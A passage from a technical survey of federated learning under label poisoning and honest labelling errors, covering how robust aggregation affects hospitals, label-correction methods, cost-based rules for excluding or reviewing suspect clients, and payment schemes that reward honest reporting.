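*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks without a server, in which each client combines its model with its neighbours' models. How well a robust rule works then depends on the worst neighbourhood. If 10% of all clients have wrong labels but they make up a third of one client's neighbourhood, that client may lose more by filtering than by averaging. Again, averaging has the advantage only when data differ strongly between clients.

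### Which hospitals lose influence

Most of these experiments used artificial clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested the rules on medical data split by the real hospitals they came from. Every hospital was honest, but the server was set to defend against one attacker. The rules reduced the influence of the hospital whose updates were most unusual, which was not always the smallest hospital.

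In a federation of four heart clinics, the most unusual clinic was also the smallest, a Swiss one with 30 training patients. The ordinary median gave it about half of an equal share of the influence. Surprisingly, this raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 72.8%, and accuracy at the worst-served clinic from 66.6% to 69.8%. When Malkani weighted the median by the number of patients, the Swiss clinic's influence fell to zero, and accuracy at the worst-served clinic was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under federated averaging. These figures are rough because there were only four clinics and 16 Swiss test patients.

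In a federation of six centres with pictures of skin lesions, the largest centre lost the most influence under the unweighted median. It held 53% of the training pictures but had less than half of an equal share of the influence. Accuracy averaged over the diagnoses fell from 49.6% to 44.3%. Krum had a similar problem with breast-cancer data from six regions. It chose Canada, which had only 40 patients, more than four times as often as it would have under equal shares. The model ordered 69% of comparable pairs of patients correctly by survival, compared with 82% under plain averaging.

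Weighting by dataset size does not solve the problem. A weighted median is the value at which the running total of the weights reaches one half, so a centre with 53% of the weight always determines it. In the skin federation, the largest centre determined every parameter, and accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1% with the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under federated averaging. If the largest centre had wrong labels, its errors would pass in full into the shared model. Malkani recommends ignoring size when choosing which updates to keep, then applying weights.

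FOCUS can also penalise a hospital with unusual patients, which FedPCA tries to prevent. Without such protection, a loss of accuracy on rare cases is easy to overlook. Suppose ten hospitals have 1,000 scans each, and one of them holds 90 of the 100 scans that show a rare disease. Excluding that hospital removes 10% of all scans but 90% of those that show the disease. If the model then recognises 20% of such cases instead of 80%, the additional errors lower its overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

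Malkani also measured what the other hospitals lose when the server shuts one out. For each attack, he trained a matching model without the attacking hospital. The difference between this model and one trained with all hospitals honest is the loss from missing data, and any further loss is damage from the attack. When Cleveland, the largest heart clinic, attacked, median aggregation lost 19.1 points to missing data and none to the attack. Plain averaging lost less in total, with 8.2 points from missing data and 7.2 from the attack. These figures are averages over several attacks, which included tampering with the update as well as label flipping.

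If Cleveland were malicious, the other clients could not rely on its data anyway. But if it had merely confused its label codes, they would lose the 19 points by discarding patient records that needed only new labels.

An excluded hospital's own patients may lose even more. A model trained without the Hungarian clinic was up to 34 points less accurate on that clinic's patients, depending on the aggregation rule, and for one skin centre the loss was 42 points. Sending the finished model to the excluded hospital would not prevent this, since the figures already measure that model's accuracy there. The hospital might do better by training its own model, but Malkani did not test this.

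## Correcting labels and readmitting the client

Excluding a hospital discards its scans along with its wrong labels. Label correction keeps the scans and replaces the labels that look wrong, usually with the shared model's predictions, so the hospital can rejoin training. In *FedCorr* (2022), Xu, Chen and colleagues argued for this approach. They criticised defences that treat the most unusual clients as malicious, since "dissimilar clients are not necessarily malicious" and their data could be useful once the labels are corrected.

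### How correction works

The malware defence Fed-RoSeC, from Augello and colleagues, follows the usual steps:

1. The server trains a model using only the clients it trusts.
2. Each suspect client downloads this model and computes its loss on every example.
3. The client fits a Gaussian mixture with two groups to these losses.
4. It takes the examples that almost certainly belong to the high-loss group and replaces their labels with the model's predictions.
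5. It estimates how many errors remain. If the estimate is closer to the trusted clients' level than to the suspects', the client rejoins training. Otherwise it tries again with a newer model.

Suppose the low-loss group contains 70% of a hospital's scans and has a mean loss of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The high-loss group contains the other 30%, with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The probability that a scan with loss $\ell$ belongs to the low-loss group is

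$$P(\text{low}\mid\ell)=\frac{0.7\,N(\ell;0.2,0.3)}{0.7\,N(\ell;0.2,0.3)+0.3\,N(\ell;3.0,1.0)},$$

where $N(\ell;m,s)$ is the height at $\ell$ of a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Augello and colleagues set the cutoff where this probability is 5%, which here means a loss of 1.28.

| Scan | Client's label | Model's probability for that label | Loss | $P(\text{low})$ | Model's prediction | Label after correction |
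|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Benign | 0.95 | 0.05 | Over 99% | Benign (0.95) | Benign |
| B | Malignant | 0.80 | 0.22 | Over 99% | Malignant (0.80) | Malignant |
| C | Benign | 0.30 | 1.20 | 13% | Malignant (0.65) | Benign |
| D | Benign | 0.05 | 3.00 | Under 0.1% | Malignant (0.93) | Malignant |
| E | Malignant | 0.02 | 3.91 | Under 0.1% | Normal (0.55) | Normal |

Scan C keeps its label because the evidence against it is too weak. Scan E gets a new label even though the model's prediction has low confidence. FedCorr guards against this by also requiring high confidence. With a threshold of 0.7, for instance, E would keep its old label.

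This caution seems to help. When Augello and colleagues relabelled random members of the high-loss group instead of those with the highest losses, the final model detected malware less well.

The test in step 5 is too easy to pass. Relabelling scan D lowers its loss from 3.00 to 0.07, whether or not the tumour is malignant, because the new label is the model's own prediction. A low loss after correction shows only that the client's labels now match the model's predictions. Someone would have to check a sample of the new labels independently to find out whether they are right.

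Some clients still fail the test after labels stop changing. Fed-RoSeC then has them replace all their labels with the model's predictions, so they contribute their examples but none of their own labels.

### FedCorr

FedCorr starts without any trusted clients. To find clients with noisy labels, it has each client measure how widely its model's predictions spread out, using a local dimension based on how quickly the number of neighbouring predictions grows with distance. If doubling the radius around a prediction doubles the number of other predictions inside, they lie roughly along a line, which has dimension 1. If the number quadruples, they are spread over a surface, which has dimension 2. With correct labels, the predictions form a tight cluster for each class. Wrong labels pull some predictions towards other clusters in various directions, which raises the dimension.

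The server adds up each client's scores over several passes through the federation and sorts the clients into two groups. Clients in the noisier group correct their most suspect labels after each pass. The server then trains the model further on clients with an estimated error rate below 10%, and the others correct their labels again with this better model. Finally, all clients join ordinary federated averaging.

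In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, 80% of the clients had between half and all of their labels replaced by random ones. FedCorr reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for federated averaging. Label correction accounted for only a small part of the gain, since FedCorr still reached 88.8% without it. Accuracy fell further, to 83.8%, without the extra training on cleaner clients, and to 72.7% when the first stage no longer trained clients one at a time.

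FedCorr was slightly more accurate when 40% of clients were noisy (94.0–94.2%) than when none were (93.8%). Xu and colleagues suspect this is because correction also introduces errors, but their other results don't support that explanation. Without correction, accuracy was also higher with noisy clients (93.6–93.7%) than with none (92.9%), and on entirely clean data it was higher with correction than without. The differences are small enough to be chance.

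FedCorr adds up each client's scores over time, so a client that joins late has a low total and can pass as clean, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could exploit this by leaving and rejoining under another name.

### Learning the labels during training

FedELC, the method in *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction*, changes labels gradually. After a warm-up period, the server identifies noisy clients from their losses in each class. For every example, a noisy client then keeps an estimated label, which is a set of probabilities that starts almost entirely on the original label. Training adjusts these probabilities together with the model's parameters, so as to reduce

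$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\alpha L_{\text{original}}+\beta L_{\text{spread}} .$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is high when the model's prediction differs from the estimated label, and $L_{\text{original}}$ is high when the estimated label has moved away from the original one. $L_{\text{spread}}$ is high when the model's prediction is spread over several classes. $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.5.

At the end of its local training, the client averages the estimate with the model's prediction. Suppose a picture was labelled "cat", the estimate has moved to 60% cat and 40% dog, and the model predicts 10% cat and 90% dog. The average is 35% cat and 65% dog. FedELC then sharpens this preference by multiplying the averages by ten and applying softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. With ten classes, the result is 94% dog. The procedure lengthens a noisy client's training time by about 30%.

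*Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, MaskedOptim. It applies $L_{\text{spread}}$ only to the 80% of examples with the lowest losses in each batch, because pushing the model towards confident predictions on mislabelled examples could entrench the errors. A noisy client also returns a blend of 80% its own model and 20% the shared model it received, and the server combines all models using a geometric median.

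The table gives results from their experiments with 100 clients. FedNoRo is a useful comparison because it finds noisy clients in the same way but does not correct their labels. The figures are average recall for CIFAR-10, accuracy for Clothing1M and F1 score for the news articles.

| Data and errors | Federated averaging | FedNoRo | FedELC | MaskedOptim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0–40% symmetric noise | 63.0 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
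| CIFAR-10, 0–80% symmetric noise | 45.3 | 57.4 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, human errors | 73.4 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Clothing1M, labels from web text | 69.3 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 71.9 |
| News articles, 0–80% symmetric noise | 58.8 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 57.3 |

MaskedOptim's advantage over FedNoRo is clearest with heavy simulated noise. On human labelling errors, the two performed almost equally, so their large gain over federated averaging probably came from something they share, such as their adjustment for each client's mix of classes. On news articles, federated averaging did slightly better than all three.

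FedELC also failed to identify the noisy clients when the labelling errors were human. The server still divided the clients into a "clean" and a "noisy" group, but both had about 40% wrong labels, so it had no good reason for correcting only one group.

*FedClean* (Jiang and Zhang, 2025) selects clean examples rather than clean clients. Each client applies a noisy-label method designed for a single dataset to select the examples whose labels are probably right, and the clients train a shared model on these. *FedClean* then uses both the client's local method and the shared model to correct labels. This seems better suited to a federation in which every client makes some errors. It may not help a hospital that has consistently swapped two codes, because the local method would accept the wrong labels as a regular pattern and only the shared model could reveal the error.

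### When correction does harm

Correction also turns some right labels into wrong ones. Let $\rho$ be the share of a client's labels that are wrong, $r$ the share of those that correction puts right, and $f$ the share of right labels that it spoils. Afterwards, the share of wrong labels is

$$\rho_{\text{new}}=\rho(1-r)+(1-\rho)f .$$

With $r=0.7$ and $f=0.05$, a client with 30% wrong labels has 12.5% after correction. A careful client with 5% wrong labels has 6.3% after correction, so the process makes its labels worse. *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony* (2022) reports a mild case of this, in which its label estimates introduced a few errors at clean clients, but too few to affect training noticeably.

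The harm can be much greater if the model making the corrections has learned from wrong labels, as happened to FedCorr in the malware experiments described earlier. FedCorr reduced the errors when about 20% of the labels were wrong, but increased them at 55% and did even worse at 76%. Fed-RoSeC brought the share of wrong labels below 10% in all three cases.

FedCorr had handled a similar amount of noise in its hardest test, where about 60% of all labels were random. The pattern of the errors explains the difference, because the shared model can correct labels as long as the right label is still the most common one for examples of a given kind. In FedCorr's test, which had ten classes and random errors, a picture of a cat still had the label "cat" about 46% of the time and each wrong label only 6% of the time. With two classes and 55% wrong labels, the wrong label is more common than the right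 one.

*Learning Locally, Revising Globally* found that the shared model memorises wrong labels slowly, which suggests that its predictions can remain reliable during training. This gives some support for relying on the model, but slow memorisation is little protection against an error that most clients share, since the model would learn that error as an ordinary pattern.

Trusting the wrong client can also spread errors. FedSIR, by Gholami and colleagues, corrects a noisy client's labels by comparing the features of its pictures with those of each class at the clean clients. As explained earlier, a client that has swapped all its labels passes FedSIR's test for clean clients. Other clients could then correct their labels partly against its swapped classes.

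### Correct labels that the model rejects

Correct labels for rare cases can have a high loss, and correction may then overwrite them. Suppose a hospital has 90 correctly labelled scans of a rare cancer, and the shared model recognises only 18 of them and confidently classifies the other 72 as benign. Correction would relabel these 72 scans "benign". Excluding the hospital would at least have kept them out of training. Training on them with the wrong labels would lead the next model to miss the cancer, and that model would probably classify such scans as benign with even more confidence.

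Correction based on loss alone also ignores the client's usual errors, which FedSO takes into account. Peng and colleagues calculate that, with 100 classes and 40% of labels wrong, the errors being spread evenly across the other classes, a label to which the model gives a probability of only 5% is still right about 89% of the time, so replacing such labels would usually do harm.

FedSO changes only a label's weight, so it also avoids choosing a replacement label, which is difficult when the client's errors are scattered and give no hint of the true class. On CIFAR-100, accounting for each client's labelling habits raised accuracy from 61.4% to 68.0% when the model used to check the labels had not trained on them, but lowered it from 65.0% to 63.3% when it had. Methods that use the shared model to correct labels it has already trained on could lose accuracy in the same way.

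Some examples have no single right label. *Trustworthy Federated Label Distribution Learning under Annotation Quality Disparity* (Wu, Kou and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks such as judging the emotion in a photograph. If experts cast seven votes for "sadness" and three for "neutral", the label is 70% sadness and 30% neutral. Replacing it with "sadness" alone would discard the minority's view.

Their method, FedQual, leaves the labels unchanged but pulls the client's training towards the shared model's predictions. The fewer annotators a client has for each picture, the stronger the pull. With $q$ annotators out of a maximum of ten, the weight on agreement with the shared model is

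$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5(0.5-q/10)}} .$$

This gives 0.08 for ten annotators, 0.50 for five and 0.88 for one. The client's own labels get the remaining weight.

Early in training, the server also takes quality into account. Suppose one client has 1,000 pictures with two annotators each, and another has 300 pictures with ten each. Their weights start out proportional to 2,000 and 3,000, or 40% and 60%. The server then gradually shifts to counting pictures alone, which gives 77% and 23%, on the assumption that the pull from the shared model will by then have made the first client's updates more reliable.

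Wu and colleagues also derive the best strength of correction in a simplified model:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\delta^2} .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the error caused by the client's noisy labels, and $\delta^2$ measures how far the shared model is from the best model for that client's data. If $\sigma^2=4$ and $\delta^2=1$, the best correction strength is 0.8. For a specialist clinic with equally noisy labels but $\delta^2=16$, it is 0.2. FedQual's own formula depends on the number of annotators and ignores $\delta^2$, so it would correct both clients equally strongly. That could suppress the unusual judgements that make the clinic valuable.

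Wu and colleagues tested FedQual on four sets of pictures, each judged by ten experts. They measured the distance between the model's predictions and the experts' votes, with zero as a perfect match. On one set of emotion pictures, FedQual lowered this distance from 0.342 under federated averaging to 0.253. On an image-quality set, it lowered the distance from 0.252 to 0.116, but FedProx, an older method that doesn't use information about annotators, reached 0.120. On another emotion set, the pull towards the shared model made results worse when used alone, and FedQual beat federated averaging only when the server also adjusted the weights.

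The number of annotators is also a crude measure of quality. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one specialist may label better than several amateurs, and that a malicious client could overstate how many annotators it has. A client that claimed ten annotators instead of one would start with ten times the weight and would escape almost all correction.

### Very noisy clients as negative examples

FedNed, a 2023 method, uses clients with extremely noisy labels without correcting those labels. According to Jiang and colleagues, it uses an additional dataset to train the shared model to move away from these clients' predictions. If such a client's model identifies a picture as a dog, the shared model learns to give "dog" a lower probability. This points to the right answer in a two-class task but leaves nine possibilities when there are ten classes.

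In their summary, Jiang and colleagues call these clients malicious, but the method identifies them by the amount of noise. An honest hospital with reversed codes could therefore also be used as a negative example. If the hospital then fixed its codes and the server did not detect the change, the hospital's correct predictions would push the shared model towards wrong answers.

### Correction depends on the client

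The experiments with Fed-RoSeC, FedCorr, FedELC, MaskedOptim and FedQual all simulated clients that ran the correction as instructed, but a malicious client could skip it.

In FedCorr, a client's false report could also affect honest clients' labels. Each client computes its own dimension score and estimated error rate. An attacker that reports an error rate below 10% joins the group that trains the model for the next round of corrections, so it gets some influence over the labels that other clients receive.

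The server can compare a client's reported label corrections with its model updates. If a client claims to have corrected 30% of its labels in one class, its last-layer update for that class should change noticeably, so an unchanged update would be suspicious. This check would not catch an attacker that really corrects its labels, regains full weight and later flips them again.

### Replacing labels or helping people

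Software correction changes the labels in one dataset but does not teach the hospital's staff anything, so next year's scans will probably have the same errors. The FedELC and MaskedOptim papers suggest that people could also compare the estimated labels with the originals and recheck only the examples where the two differ.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 300 of them with wrong labels, and the model's predictions differ from 280 of the wrong labels and 50 of the right ones. If software replaces all 330 labels and corrects the 280 wrong ones, 70 labels are wrong afterwards, including 20 errors it missed and 50 it introduced. If a specialist instead examines the 330 scans and labels each one correctly, only the 20 missed errors remain, and the specialist has examined about a third of the scans.

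The list of disagreements may also reveal the cause. If the model classifies nearly every disputed "benign" scan as malignant and nearly every disputed "malignant" scan as benign, the staff can check whether they have swapped the two codes. If they have, swapping them back corrects every affected label, including those for rare tumours that the model would have got wrong. If the disagreements are mostly about faint or ambiguous scans, it is more likely that the staff lacked the skill to label them. They might repeat their errors if they reviewed the scans again, so the hospital would need an outside specialist to do it.

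## Choosing a response when the cause is uncertain

The server's operator has to decide which suspect hospitals to review, exclude or leave alone, usually without knowing why their labels are wrong. Reviewing a hospital's labels takes a specialist's time, and the hospital adds nothing to the model until the review is finished. The right choice depends on how likely malice is and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

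### Most suspects are honest

Take an invented federation of 100 clients whose detector catches nearly every attacker and rarely flags a careful client.

| Client | Number | Chance of a flag | Expected flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2 | 95% | 1.90 | 12% |
| Mistaken | 20 | 60% | 12.00 | 78% |
| Careful | 78 | 2% | 1.56 | 10% |
| All | 100 | | 15.46 | 100% |

A flagged client has only a 12% chance of being malicious, because mistaken clients outnumber malicious ones ten to one. Even if the detector caught every attacker and never flagged a careful client, that chance would rise only to 14%.

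### When exclusion is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged client is malicious, $h$ the cost of excluding an honest client and $m$ the cost of keeping a malicious one. Excluding the client has an expected cost of $(1-p)h$, and keeping it has an expected cost of $pm$. Exclusion is cheaper when $(1-p)h<pm$, which means

$$p>\frac{h}{h+m}.$$

If $m$ is nine times $h$, the threshold is 0.10. In the example, 12% of the flagged clients are malicious, which is above the threshold, so the operator should exclude all of them even though 88% are honest. With $h=1$, excluding them all gives an expected loss of 13.6, compared with 17.1 for keeping them.

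This conclusion is sensitive to the ratio of $m$ to $h$, which few operators will know precisely. If $m$ is seven times $h$, the threshold rises to 12.5%, just above the actual 12.3%, and the operator should keep them all.

The harm $h$ of excluding an honest client also varies between clients. Excluding a hospital whose labels are worthless may do no harm, while excluding one that holds most of the scans of a rare disease can badly damage the model, as Malkani's measurements suggest. The operator can therefore set a separate threshold for each client. If losing a hospital would do as much harm as keeping an attacker, excluding it makes sense only when it is more likely than not to be malicious.

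### Holding updates back during a review

The operator can also hold a client's updates back while somebody checks its labels. Let $r$ be the cost of the review and $d$ the cost of going without an honest client in the meantime. Reviews can go wrong too, so let $a$ be the share of malicious clients that pass and $b$ the share of honest clients that fail. The expected cost of a hold is

$$r+(1-p)(d+bh)+p\,a\,m .$$

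If training lasts 200 rounds and every round is equally valuable, a 20-round hold loses a tenth as much as a full exclusion, so $d=0.1$. Suppose a review adds a loss of 0.2, passes 20% of malicious clients and fails 5% of honest ones, with $h=1$ and $m=9$ as before.

| Response | Cost per flagged client | Cost for all 15.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1.11 | 17.1 |
| Exclude | 0.88 | 13.6 |
| Hold and review | 0.55 | 8.5 |

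With these losses, holding has the lowest expected loss when the probability of malice is between about 5% and 25%. Below that range, the operator would lose too much by reviewing harmless clients, and above it, too many attackers would pass the review. Holding also stops being the best response if the loss from a review exceeds about 0.52, or if waiting reduces the value of an honest client's contribution by more than about 0.47. Waiting could have that effect near the end of training, when few rounds are left to use the client's data.

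The calculation leaves out the benefit of repairing labels. If each mistaken client that passes the review returns with better labels and is worth 0.3 more than before, the total cost falls from 8.5 to 5.1. As with any label correction, someone other than the client should check a sample of the new labels.

### How many attackers to expect

The 2% in the example is a guess, and many papers assume far more. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) allows for any number of malicious clients below half. Its defence needs an honest majority to define normal behaviour, so this limit is not an estimate of how common attackers are.

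*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) considers what an attack would cost. Leading attacks at the time assumed control of up to 25% of clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones. They would have to buy phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hijacked ones, then evade security software and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

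Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that realistically up to 0.1% of clients falsify data and up to 0.01% tamper with updates, which requires breaking into the device. These figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of real attacks. With 0.1% of clients falsifying their data, the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%.

The newer *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing with 1–10% malicious clients instead of the usual 20–50%. This is still far above the earlier estimate, but the study simulated only 100 clients, so a single attacker already made up 1%. The server also chose clients at random, which makes it hard for attackers to act together. If it picks 10 of 100 clients, about 70 must be malicious for a 99% chance that at least four of them take part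 in a given round. Under such conditions, several attacks that had seemed consistently strong became unstable or stopped working.

A lower share of attackers changes the best response. In a federation of a million phones, where 0.1% are malicious and 20% are honest but mislabel data, the same detector would flag about 137,000 phones, of which only 950, or 0.7%, would be malicious. Excluding the flagged phones is worthwhile only if keeping a malicious phone does at least 143 times as much harm as excluding an honest one. A phone that only falsifies its own labels is unlikely to do that much harm.

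### Hospitals and phones

| | Hospitals with a contract | Anonymous phones |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to about 100 | Thousands to billions |
| Identity | Known, with legal liability | An account or device that may be fake |
| Contact | The operator can call the staff | At most a message in the app |
| Audit | An expert can check scans on the premises | Nobody can inspect the data |
| Value of one client's data | Sometimes irreplaceable | Usually negligible |
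| Return under a new name | Difficult | Cheap if the service does not check identity |

A hold suits hospitals, because the operator can find out what went wrong and may lose a lot by excluding the wrong one. Malice is also less likely. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks by banks or hospitals themselves impractical, since the organisations would risk breach of contract and criminal liability. They found falsified data completely ineffective in such federations, but they tested only false data from the organisations' own users, such as bank customers, and not scans mislabelled by hospital staff.

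For phones, a review is rarely possible, and a phone will probably take part only once. Permanent exclusion may also achieve little. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) distinguish attackers who take over real clients from those who create fake ones. Compromised clients are usually less than 1% of the total, but fake ones can exceed 10% on poorly protected services. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in a hundred runs the target app. A compromised client then costs $100 and a fake one $1, so an attacker can replace a banned fake client for a dollar.

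It is therefore more practical to limit the influence of every phone. One way is norm bounding, in which the server shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit $\tau$:

$$\Delta_i\leftarrow\Delta_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\right).$$

With $\tau=2$, norm bounding shrinks an update of length 10 to a fifth of its size and leaves one of length 1.5 unchanged. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, it kept accuracy loss below one percentage point in most settings with 1% of clients malicious. They also found that capping how much data each client can contribute works well against falsified labels. Both limits apply to every client, so the operator does not have to decide who is malicious. Neither limit corrects labels, and an error that many phones share can still get into the model.

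Many operators would have to add protections such as robust aggregation rules themselves. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues reviewed list such a rule.

### Does intent matter?

There is a good case for treating all harmful updates alike. A missed tumour harms the patient just as much when the wrong labels were an honest mistake. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that, for a detector, an attack on overall accuracy is no different from an arbitrary system failure. A rule based only on the quality of a client's labels is also easier to apply consistently. The operator does not have to accuse anyone, and an attacker gains nothing by claiming good intentions.

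One reason to ask about intent is that clients who have done the same damage may behave differently in future. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes on-off label flipping, in which the attacker behaves well until the server trusts it, attacks for a while, and then behaves well again to recover its reputation. A hospital that has corrected an honest coding error has no reason to do this.

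Suppose two hospitals, one mistaken and one malicious, have done equal damage and both now have clean labels. Readmitting either brings a benefit of 1, and a relapse would do harm of 9. If the mistaken hospital has a 5% chance of relapsing, the expected value of readmitting it is $1-0.05\times9=0.55$. If the malicious one has an 80% chance, the expected value is $1-0.8\times9=-6.2$. An operator that looks only at the current labels would readmit both.

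Intent also affects what kind of help is useful and whether to warn other federations. The operator needs evidence from outside the training process to make these decisions. In the example, 88% of flagged clients are honest, so a flag can justify a brief hold but not an accusation, which could damage an honest hospital's reputation well beyond the federation.

Intent therefore matters less for combining updates than for readmitting a client, penalising it or reporting it to others.

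### How clients respond to the rules

If every client that reports an honest mistake gets its full weight back, attackers will report honest mistakes too. The operator can discourage this by setting the same conditions for every client. For example, a client might have to submit labels that pass an independent check, then go through a period of reduced weight and unannounced checks. An attacker could still meet these conditions and attack again later, but it would have to supply correct labels in the meantime.

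Harsh penalties can drive away honest clients that the federation could have helped, yet fail to deter attackers. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a hospital, and the operator fines every flagged client 20. With the detector from the first example, a careful hospital expects to pay 0.4, so it stays. An honest hospital that knows its labels are unreliable expects to pay 12, so it leaves. An attacker that stands to gain 50 expects to pay 19, so it stays.

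### Payments that make honesty worthwhile

Some clients, like the rational workers that Christoforou and colleagues describe, will distort their contributions if it benefits them. They are neither mistaken nor malicious in the usual sense, and several papers prove that payments can give such clients a reason to be honest in federated learning.

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study firms that want a good model for themselves and poor ones for their rivals. In the simplest version, each firm reports a number $x_i$, and all want to estimate the true average. Without penalties, firms always gain by distorting their reports further, so cooperation breaks down. The proposed remedy charges firm $i$

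$$c\,(x_i-\bar x)^2-\frac{c}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(x_j-\bar x)^2,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average report, $N$ is the number of firms and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. What some firms pay, others receive.

Suppose one of ten firms adds random noise with an average square of 100. This raises each rival's squared error by $100/10^2=1$. The firm's own report moves away from the average by nine-tenths of the noise, which adds $81c$ to its charge. It gets back $c$ because the noise also moves the average away from its rivals' reports, so the net charge is $80c$. If the firm values a unit of damage to its rivals at one unit of money, cheating does not pay when $c>1/80$. Dorner and colleagues prove that honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, so no firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

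Honest firms with unusual data can face the same charge. If nine hospitals truthfully report 0 and the tenth truthfully reports 10, the tenth also pays $80c$. In the proof, everyone draws data from a common distribution, so unusual results are due to chance and the charges average out to zero. But a specialist clinic would know in advance that its data are different. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that such clients may not join, and recommend the scheme for firms rather than individuals. They also warn that a large group of colluding clients could shift the average and reduce its own penalties.

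They propose a version without money, in which the server sends less accurate estimates to clients with suspicious reports. They discovered that their original theorem for this version was wrong when they used a language model to help translate the proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A client that ignores the server's estimates loses nothing when the server makes them less accurate, and can do unlimited damage to the others. The corrected theorem assumes that every client relies on the server to some extent, so it does not cover an attacker that only wants to ruin the model.

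*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy et al., 2024) shows that clients can have a motive to distort their updates even if they don't intend harm. In one example, four clients train a model with a single parameter, and the best compromise value is 1.25. One client prefers 0, so it triples its gradient and pulls the result down to 0.94. Its own loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the loss of a client that prefers 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

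Their remedy charges clients for large updates:

$$c\left(\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert\Delta_j\rVert^2\right).$$

If three clients send updates with squared lengths of 1, 1 and 4, the third pays $3c$ and the others receive $1.5c$ each. Chakarov and colleagues prove that, for a suitable $c$ and if the other clients are honest, a client does almost as well by being honest as by any exaggeration. The theorem covers clients that enlarge their updates or add noise to them, but not clients that reverse the direction of their updates, as label flippers can. An honest client with wrong labels may also pay more, because labels that contradict the model produce larger gradients.

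Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, propose rewarding clients for agreeing with each other. In one version, clients use their own models to classify a shared set of unlabelled examples. A client earns a point when it agrees with another client on the same example. It loses a point when its answer to one example matches the other client's answer to a different example, so guessing earns nothing on average.

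Suppose there are two equally common classes and the other client is right 90% of the time.

| Client | Agreement on the same example | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 82% | 0.32 |
| Right 70% of the time | 66% | 0.16 |
| Guesses | 50% | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time, then reverses every answer | 18% | −0.32 |

An older scheme paid for any consistent relationship between answers, so clients that reversed their labels could earn the full reward. Witt and colleagues prove that their rule makes honest reporting the most profitable strategy if most clients are honest and do not systematically confuse one class with another. A hospital that swaps its codes by mistake violates the second condition and earns −0.32, as an attacker would. If most hospitals made the same mistake, the rule would reward it. In a factory test with five clients and 672 pictures of circuit boards,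 the rule gave a low-quality client less weight, but this result does not show whether the rule can detect dishonesty.

Other schemes compare or value the data itself. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and Chen, 2025) proposes rewarding participants whose data resemble everyone else's, which discourages fabrication by making truthful sharing an exact or approximate equilibrium. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) identifies a class of valuation rules under which clients do best by reporting truthfully, and proposes one based on Shapley values.

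Such incentives can fail when participants supply some of the test data. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026), a participant scored partly on its own test data could raise its reward by adding synthetic examples that only it could predict well. A hospital that supplied both its training labels and the test data used to judge them could probably do the same, so the operator should test each hospital on data from elsewhere.
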